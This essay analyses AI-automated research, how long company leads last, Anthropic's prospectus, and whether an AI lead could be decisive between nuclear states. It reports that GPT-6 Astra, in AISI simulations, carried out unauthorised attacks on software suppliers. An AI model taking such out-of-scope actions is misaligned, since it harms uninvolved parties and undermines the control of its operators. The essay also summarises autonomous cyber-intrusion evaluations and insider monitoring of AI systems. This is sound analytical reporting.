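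Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors ask how much each better model would have to add to research for the loop to sustain itself now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is about 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) grows 2.7-fold. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

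Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI didn't help researchers then and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. That is well below 15 percent, but an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, productivity rose by 19 percent per point. If the true gain was only twofold, the increase was 9 percent per point even over those eight.

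The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would roughly halve the threshold to 7 percent. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in the summer of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

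### Two companies, three months apart

Suppose two companies have the same chips, staff and methods, but one does everything three months after the other. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(3/D) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage | Time for the follower to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 3 months |
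| 3 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3 months |

The last column stays the same whatever the shape of the curve, because the growth equation doesn't depend on who is ahead. When the leader automates its research and its progress jumps, the follower gets the same jump three months later.

The larger performance gap still matters while it lasts. If capability here means software efficiency, a company with an eightfold lead can run eight times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the follower would need eight times the chips to match it. Forethought's scenarios can also be used to convert a lead into time at today's pace of progress. If AI progresses three times as fast as today, a three-month lead is equivalent to nine months now, and at ten times the pace it is equivalent to two and a half years. But the rival will have the same model three months later, unless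 the leader uses that time to do something the rival can't undo. The performance gap also shrinks again once the leader's software gets close to its limits.

The advantage could also be brief if AI speeds up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". For instance, if a company's code already uses its chips at 50 percent of their theoretical maximum, even a perfect AI programmer can only double that. The leader would pull away for a while, then slow down, and the follower would go through the same spurt a few months later.

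The follower falls further behind in time only if it improves more slowly at each level of capability than the leader did at that level. Having fewer chips would be enough to cause this. In the growth equation with λ at 0.6, a company with twice the chips progresses about 1.5 times as fast from any given level. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and has twice the chips, so it needs one month per doubling while the follower needs a month and a half. After ten doublings, the gap has grown to eight months. If the follower has twice the leader's chips instead, it overtakes the leader after about nine doublings, so in this example the amount of compute matters more than the head start.

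A head start can, however, turn into more compute. A better model may bring in more revenue, which pays for chips that help to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and say it is evidently already running at AI companies. Investors can pay for the chips sooner if they expect the leader to win. If the leader keeps its best model for its own researchers, rivals can't use it, but the leader gives up some revenue from customers. But a follower may be able to copy or steal what the leader has found, and so improve faster than the leader did.

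Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect power to be more spread out in a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips. This is plausible because one company can improve software inside its own data centres but needs suppliers in many countries to make chips. Still, a software explosion would concentrate power for long only if the leader could act decisively in the months before rivals had their own, or could keep rivals' explosions slower.

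### Do AI researchers need more chips?

The growth equation treats research effort as if it were all thinking and leaves out the chips that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu add them by making research effort depend on research compute, K, and on cognitive labour from people or AI, L:

R = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose γ is one half, compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more research compute. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold, perhaps because the extra researchers design better experiments and waste fewer of them. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour would only double it.

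When σ is above 1, progress can accelerate under the same condition as before, r > 1. When it is 1, the returns have to be higher, because compute keeps a fixed share of the influence on research. When it is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

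They estimated σ from the compute and labour that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys a lot more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, it can presumably replace one with the other. This gave an estimate of 2.58, well above the threshold. But when they counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't make up for missing experiments at all.

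The two results come from the same 27 observations, but Whitfill and Wu make a different assumption in each about what the companies were buying. Over the decade, a unit of computing became much cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that one frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. The companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted raw computing, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, but if they wanted frontier experiments, they were paying more and more for something they apparently couldn't do without.

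The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the estimate near zero is especially unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, leaving 10 percent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio could bias the estimate of σ, but only if the true ratio changed over time.

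The high estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1. Its margin of error does include 1.

Work from 2026 hasn't resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute they give research teams, or at least ask managers how much doubling each would help. Tadepalli's model omits the chips needed for experiments and training, so the 49 percent figure applies only if chips aren't a bottleneck.

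The usual reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson write in the summary of their paper that this has happened throughout the history of AI, so a company might keep accelerating by running ever faster experiments on the same chips. That works if researchers can learn what they need from a model of a given capability, but not if they have to test each idea near the frontier, because the company will use the same algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, and a full-sized test will take as many chips as before.

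Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Claude saved computing time in TasteVal, which is an example of labour replacing compute, but each of those experiments fitted on one chip. Recent algorithmic advances may also have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this difference is inherent to the algorithms, progress could stall without bigger computers. But it might instead exist because researchers were looking for algorithms that worked well at large scale, since their employers were buying bigger computers every year.

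### What do forecasters expect?

In a conversation published on 27 November, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether the software loop would run for long on fixed chips and data. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within the next three years, the loop would produce about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to justify a higher estimate. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent and his median date for full automation at 2040.

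Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects faster research to quickly remove current weaknesses, including the enormous amount of data that models need to learn something. Erdil could accept much of this and still doubt the explosion, because automating research doesn't guarantee returns above 1.

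Until this autumn, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted their discussion, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics persuaded him most. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions.

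Patel thinks AI research needs that ability even less than mathematics does, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand things. He cites an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from existing ideas. If so, AI might produce even the rare breakthroughs by persistently recombining known methods. However, a computer can check an AI's formal proof with little computation, while a company may need thousands of chips to find out whether a training method works at scale. Patel's argument is therefore strong on whether AI can do the thinking but weaker against the compute objection.

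Critics also doubted that AI research is as easy to check as Patel suggested. Cindy Wu argued that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. It also describes a study Patel funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 in the main stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields. That makes automation more plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering is a one-time gain, in which case automating it wouldn't sustain an explosion.

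In 2014, Paul Christiano doubted that one team could outgrow the rest of the world without a very abrupt jump. He now gives a 1 in 3 chance that, unless companies slow down, there could within a year be superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). For comparison, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters in August 2025 how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the forecasters. The survey came before most of the acceleration METR later measured at Anthropic, so respondents might give higher numbers today.

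Some people who build models expect large gains but can also see why an explosion might not happen. In September Patel spoke to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, and to Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who work at smaller AI companies. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that all three found a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years plausible. Asked why an explosion might not have happened by 2036, Schulman said that models might keep seeming impressive at first and then disappoint because of poor judgement. Millidge thought they might excel at every benchmark and still struggle with the real world. O'Neill suggested that progress might require a new kind of AI that existing models cannot invent.

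In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI capabilities to improve quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The rejections are a useful check on results like TasteVal, where people supplied the problem and the score. They are less of a problem for Patel, who could reply that a company doesn't need a publishable paper if the new training method works.

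They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. AI research takes place inside the companies and requires few outsiders to change anything, so slow adoption elsewhere need not stop a leader's models from getting much better. But it could delay the leader's revenue. A hospital or a bank may take years to reorganise its work around a new model, and until it does, the leader has less revenue to spend on buying more chips than its rivals.

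## Could rival companies catch up with a leader?

A company with the best AI model can charge a high price for work that no other model can do, but only until a rival's model can do it too. Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies train AI models, describes open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) as in "perpetual catch-up". Once an open-weight model can handle a task, the price of that task falls steeply, but by then the best closed models can usually do a more valuable one. The value of a lead therefore depends on how long rivals take to match each advance and on what the leader does in the meantime.

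### What a lead earns

Anthropic's position in 2026 suggests that a lead can bring in a lot of money but may still be short-lived. The company took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of its prospectus. In late May it overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, at nearly $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A few days later, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns xAI, but said the lead could be fleeting, particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

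Revenue then rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so it is hard to know how much of the slowdown came from rivals catching up.

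About 83 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, so many customers can probably move work to another model without waiting for a subscription to end. But Huxiu puts Anthropic's net revenue retention rate at about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Apparently a company can lose some of its reputation for having the best model and still grow quickly, at least for a few months.

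### How long have leads lasted?

Analysts usually measure a lead by how long a follower's model takes to match a score that the leader's model has already reached. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, did this with an average of four benchmarks, in which the best result of each era counts as 100. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR adapted for its work at Anthropic. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks with about 110 data points, separates tests with public questions from those with secret questions.

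| Leader | Follower | Lag | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | About 16 months | SemiAnalysis, four benchmarks |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | About 7 months | SemiAnalysis, four benchmarks |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | About 4 months | Release dates |
| Best closed models | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, combined index |
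| Best closed models | Best open-weight models | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?*, public tests |
| Best closed models | Best open-weight models | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?*, private tests |

Open models' lag shrank considerably between 2023 and early 2025, and it hasn't clearly shrunk since. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months and about 7 points on its index. The 2026 figures are four months and 8 points, a difference too small to call a trend. Eight points is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By the conversion in Cunningham and colleagues' growth model, a follower would need about 3.4 times as much effective compute to close that gap.

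Open-weight models trail the leading models by about twice as much on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, and the makers of open-weight models may do this more. A customer whose work doesn't resemble a public benchmark would probably notice the larger gap.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are also a guide to the gap between American and Chinese developers, though a rough one because Chinese companies keep some models closed too. In a discussion of the same analysis, one reader estimated the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026. It was five months if the model is matched with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, or eight to nine months if it is matched with Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro. Some of those matches are judgement calls.

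The order among the American companies changes often, and they can reach the same advance at quite different times. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Google released one about three months later. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, published R1 a month after that, before Anthropic, which many people now regard as the leader, released its own in February 2025.

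OpenAI made o1 harder to copy by hiding most of its reasoning from users and not publishing its training recipe. But releasing o1 showed every rival that the approach worked well enough to be worth paying for, which is often the most expensive thing to find out. DeepSeek developed its own recipe, which relied mainly on rewarding a model for answers that a program could check. It then published both the method and the weights, so others could catch up even faster.

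Even so, the four-month gap understates OpenAI's lead. OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before September. In December 2024 it had also announced o3, a stronger successor that wasn't yet on sale, so R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. A company can also release a comparable product before it gets the full benefit of the method. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's recent acceleration is a delayed gain from reasoning training, Anthropic needed about a year to get the jump in pace that OpenAI had in 2024.

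### How followers catch up

The easiest way for rivals to catch up is to use published research. For example, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a method, from a paper posted in November 2026, that any company can try on a small model. The researchers give the model better prompts, tools and rules for tasks it has failed, then train it on the attempts that succeed. On a test that involves using several apps, this training raised the model's success rate from about 40 percent to 62 percent when it was tested without the extra help, compared with 53 percent after standard training.

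Automated research should make such ideas much quicker to try. One Anthropic researcher told METR that experiments that used to take a day or two to implement take almost no effort with Mythos Preview. A follower with a comparable agent could test most of the promising papers in its field and keep whatever worked. But agents can only copy what companies publish, and companies have more reason to keep quiet if each result speeds up the next one. Anthropic has already removed material from METR's report because it might help other developers. Some gains may also be hard to publish, such as hundreds of small fixes to one company's code.

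Staff who change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, including which ideas failed. Automation probably reduces how much rivals can learn this way, because a growing share of what a company learns is in the work of its agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and staff can't take with them what they never read. But a researcher who knows which direction worked would still help a rival a lot, since the rival's own agents could fill in the details. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise, which suggests that they agree.

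In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. DeepSeek openly used the output of its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distillation costs much less than discovering the same abilities from scratch, but the follower needs access to the stronger model. If a company sells a research agent to the public, rivals can train their models on the way it plans experiments and interprets the results. If the company only uses the agent internally, rivals have to learn from whichever older model is on sale.

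Theft would get around this. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second could copy in under a day. Today a stolen model is mainly useful as a product. If models did most of the research, stealing one would be more valuable, because the thief could also use it to do research, running as many copies as its chips allowed. The thief would start level with the stolen model, but its progress after that would depend on its own chips, so with half the leader's compute it would immediately start falling behind again.

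Anthropic plans for this danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's safety policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". AI gives the company better means of monitoring, but more agents also mean more accounts to monitor, with access to the code and possibly the weights.

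A follower can also buy more compute. This matters more when research is automated, because the same chips can run both the experiments and the AI researchers. In the growth model, enough extra chips can outweigh a head start. Google and a few other rich companies have this option, but it is much harder for start-ups and for Chinese developers, who face American export controls on advanced chips.

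Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from companies that build their own models. Huxiu lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Long contracts presumably protect Anthropic from being cut off, but the payments help Google expand the data centres it also uses for Gemini.

### How a leader could pull away

The leader's best way to respond to rivals is to spend its income on chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for much of its research. In the first half of 2026, that fell to 48 cents. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and had nearly $132 billion in cash.

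Huxiu puts Anthropic's commitments for computing services and leases at over $530 billion during the next eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz's total is roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year, and Anthropic's entire revenue would be about $67 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. The spending could extend Anthropic's lead, and the plan makes sense if revenue keeps growing fast. But if rivals caught up and prices fell, Anthropic would still owe the money.

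Customers provide data as well as income. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies will gain an advantage by continuously training models on user feedback. Developers who release their models' weights see little of that feedback. A small lead in quality could then attract more users, whose corrections would improve the next version. This could add to a lead in the same way as recursive self-improvement, but the corrections would come from people.

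A leader can also run more AI researchers. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, and that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development, up from nothing in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. If the work Claude led had taken no human time and everything else had gone no faster, the company's output would have risen by only about 35 percent. The real gain is larger, because staff also use Claude for large parts of the remaining work, but in August a rival whose AI led none of its research could still have been close behind.

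A follower that bought equally good models would still have to reorganise to use them, because more agents don't help much if nobody can use what they produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Between May and September, the number of code changes the company merged also rose from about 2,500 a day to more than 30,000, which was more than its code storage could handle. A team of seven designed a replacement that Claude helped to build. One Anthropic researcher guessed that even Anthropic was "just starting to fully switch over". But Anthropic has published an account of how it rebuilt the storage system, so followers may not need as long.

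Keeping the best model for internal use would increase most of these advantages. Rivals couldn't distil the model or pay for its help with their own research. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported around the start of June that the company still hadn't released it widely. Partners were using it to find and fix security holes. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for holding the model back, but its researchers still had the benefit of using it.

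Comparisons of public models can miss part of the lead, because companies use their models privately before releasing them. Suppose the leader does so for five months and a follower for two. If the follower's releases come four months after the leader's, the follower is really seven months behind. The public gap is correct only if both wait equally long, and outsiders rarely know how long either waits. METR, which saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, thought the newest of them made a lasting increase in pace more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview, which nobody could have concluded from released models.

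A company that holds back its best model gives up sales and user feedback, and its next-best model has to compete with rivals' best models. This might be tolerable for a few months, particularly for a company with $132 billion in the bank. It would be hard to sustain for several years alongside half a trillion dollars in spending commitments, unless the older models still earned enough to pay for the chips.

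### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned Nasdaq listing, became public on 26 October. It has a different legal weight from the 2023 pitch deck because a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Anthropic therefore has reason both to be accurate and to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

Anthropic writes that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development". Mowshowitz, in his reading of the document, thinks the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", Anthropic's name for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage.

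Anthropic describes the same work as a danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may grow faster than its ability to design and test safeguards, according to a Ukrainian translation in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026). It adds that as Claude does more of the research, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people might then find hard to understand or control.

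In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration in time. It also wrote that, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November it replaced that forecast with a statement that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

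A company's statement that something has happened is stronger evidence than a warning that it may happen, even if the company could benefit from appearing far ahead. Companies risk little by giving such warnings, and prospectuses contain many of them. The statement is also a change from the summer. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

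But Anthropic hasn't claimed that any model can replace its researchers. A model would meet the threshold if it could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is close to that. The threshold is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI to double the pace of progress, provided the trend looks likely to bring even faster progress. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. That is why it could write, a day earlier, that Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold.

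Counting expectations is sensible because, as Anthropic points out, a lot of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators" such as benchmark scores. METR made a similar point in July. But outsiders can't check a forecast about models they haven't seen. Anthropic doesn't name the models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expects, and it had METR leave out its forecasts, among other things. A rival can learn from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to speed up, but not whether the rival's own unreleased models are keeping pace.

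Anthropic also told investors in the 2 November version that it has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company is considering a policy change to preserve human control. Anthropic could lose the lead by keeping people involved if they became the slowest part of the process and a competitor was willing to do without them. If Mowshowitz has read the business plan correctly, Anthropic is betting that it can close the self-improvement loop fast enough to stay ahead while its staff still understand what Claude is doing.

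## When would a lead be decisive between states?

If Anthropic falls behind in AI, its customers can move to another company's model within months, but a state that falls behind still has its territory, its armed forces and, if it is Russia or China, its nuclear weapons. For a lead between nuclear powers to be decisive in anything like Bostrom's sense, the leading state would need a way to impose its will before the other caught up, without provoking a nuclear attack that made winning pointless.

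### The argument that a lead could last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would make a decisive military lead possible. He expected automated AI research to set off an intelligence explosion within a few years, and automated weapons research to follow soon after. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with military technology two or three decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He thought superintelligence might even let the leader disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them.

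Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, is more cautious and focuses more on chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the US would have such AI. He didn't expect them to stay level, because China has a larger industrial base and could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, only the US and its allies would have the technology, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become durable.

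In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He writes that against a nation three years behind, this could be like "World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen".

The weaker sides in these comparisons, Iraq in 1991 and medieval swordsmen, had no nuclear weapons, so the comparisons leave out the hardest part of the problem. Three years is also a far longer lead than anyone has had recently. At the rate Anthropic reports, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of 512 in three years, but only by a factor of 2 in four months. Amodei's comparison would fit a four-month lead only if AI progress became about nine times as fast as today.

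Amodei also has a commercial interest in this argument, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the same chips. That is a reason to check each step between better AI and power over another state. These steps take very different amounts of time.

### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks are the quickest route, because they need no factories and a model can do much of the work itself. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

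AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many best practices in cyber defence, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Two OpenAI models solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

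| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The GPT-5.6 models were new at the start of July, and evaluators were publishing results for GPT-6 Astra by September. So about three months of progress at one company separated a model that always failed from one that always succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and was nearly three times as fast. A state with a three-month lead could for a while have a weapon of this kind that its rival lacked.

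A pass-or-fail test can exaggerate the jump, however, because a model that gets stuck at the last step scores the same as one that gets nowhere. Irregular, a firm that tests models against real software and hardware, found a large but less abrupt improvement in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

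The follower may not have to wait long for a comparable model. In the summer, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would become available for anyone to download between about January and April 2027. But AISI warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

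Attacking a country is also much harder than attacking one simulated company. Money would hardly be an obstacle, since 10,000 attempts at $168 each would cost under $1.7 million. But people monitor many real networks, and an attack detected in one place can alert defenders elsewhere. The damage also may not last. When hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Attackers with much better AI could presumably do more lasting damage, but they would have to hit many systems at once and keep them down.

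The leader also has to choose between using software flaws and fixing them. If American companies fix a flaw in a widely used program, Chinese users can install the same fix. If the US government keeps the flaw secret to use in attacks, American networks stay exposed until somebody else finds it. Developers are currently fixing flaws very quickly. The Linux kernel project, whose code runs on servers all over the world, fixed more than a thousand in one month this autumn (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

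For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports this view from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who says defenders can't yet use AI as freely. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Most of today's attackers are using cheap, widely available tools on organisations that neglected basic security, so their attacks are weak evidence of what a government could do with a model that nobody else has.

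A nuclear-armed state could respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), American generals have indicated that they would do so if an attack on critical infrastructure were destructive enough. An attacker might try to prevent retaliation by breaking into the victim's nuclear command system. But if the victim noticed, its leaders might well assume that a nuclear strike was about to follow, and launch first. AI could make such a mistake more likely if it doesn't stay within its orders. In September, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

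### Weapons, intelligence and the nuclear problem

New weapons usually take much longer than new software. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. AI could shorten the design work, but a country would still have to test prototypes, build factories and train crews. Small drones are an exception, since Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly changed theirs within weeks. But a government still needs factories that can make them by the million, and China is well ahead of the US in drone manufacturing.

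Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, discussed the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). One example was a cyber strike so effective that the victim couldn't retaliate in kind. They took the idea seriously but noted that few inventions have changed the military balance immediately. The advantage usually went to whoever best reorganised to use the new technology. A state could therefore have the best AI for some time before its armed forces benefited much from it.

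AI can improve intelligence analysis quickly because governments already collect far more satellite images and intercepted messages than analysts can study. A better model could start finding patterns in them as soon as it was available. Collecting new information takes longer. For example, a navy might need thousands of sensors in the water to track submarines across an ocean, and rivals would probably notice the ships laying them.

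Finding submarines matters because they are the main reason a surprise attack on a nuclear power is so dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after being hit. Russia and China keep some of their weapons on submarines and on vehicles that move around, so that an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. If an attacker has a probability p of destroying each weapon, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all n of them is

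pⁿ

Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker can destroy each with 99 percent probability. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would is about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would have to fail less than once in 2,800 attempts. A few surviving weapons could kill millions of people, so AI that made an attack far more effective might still not make it worth trying.

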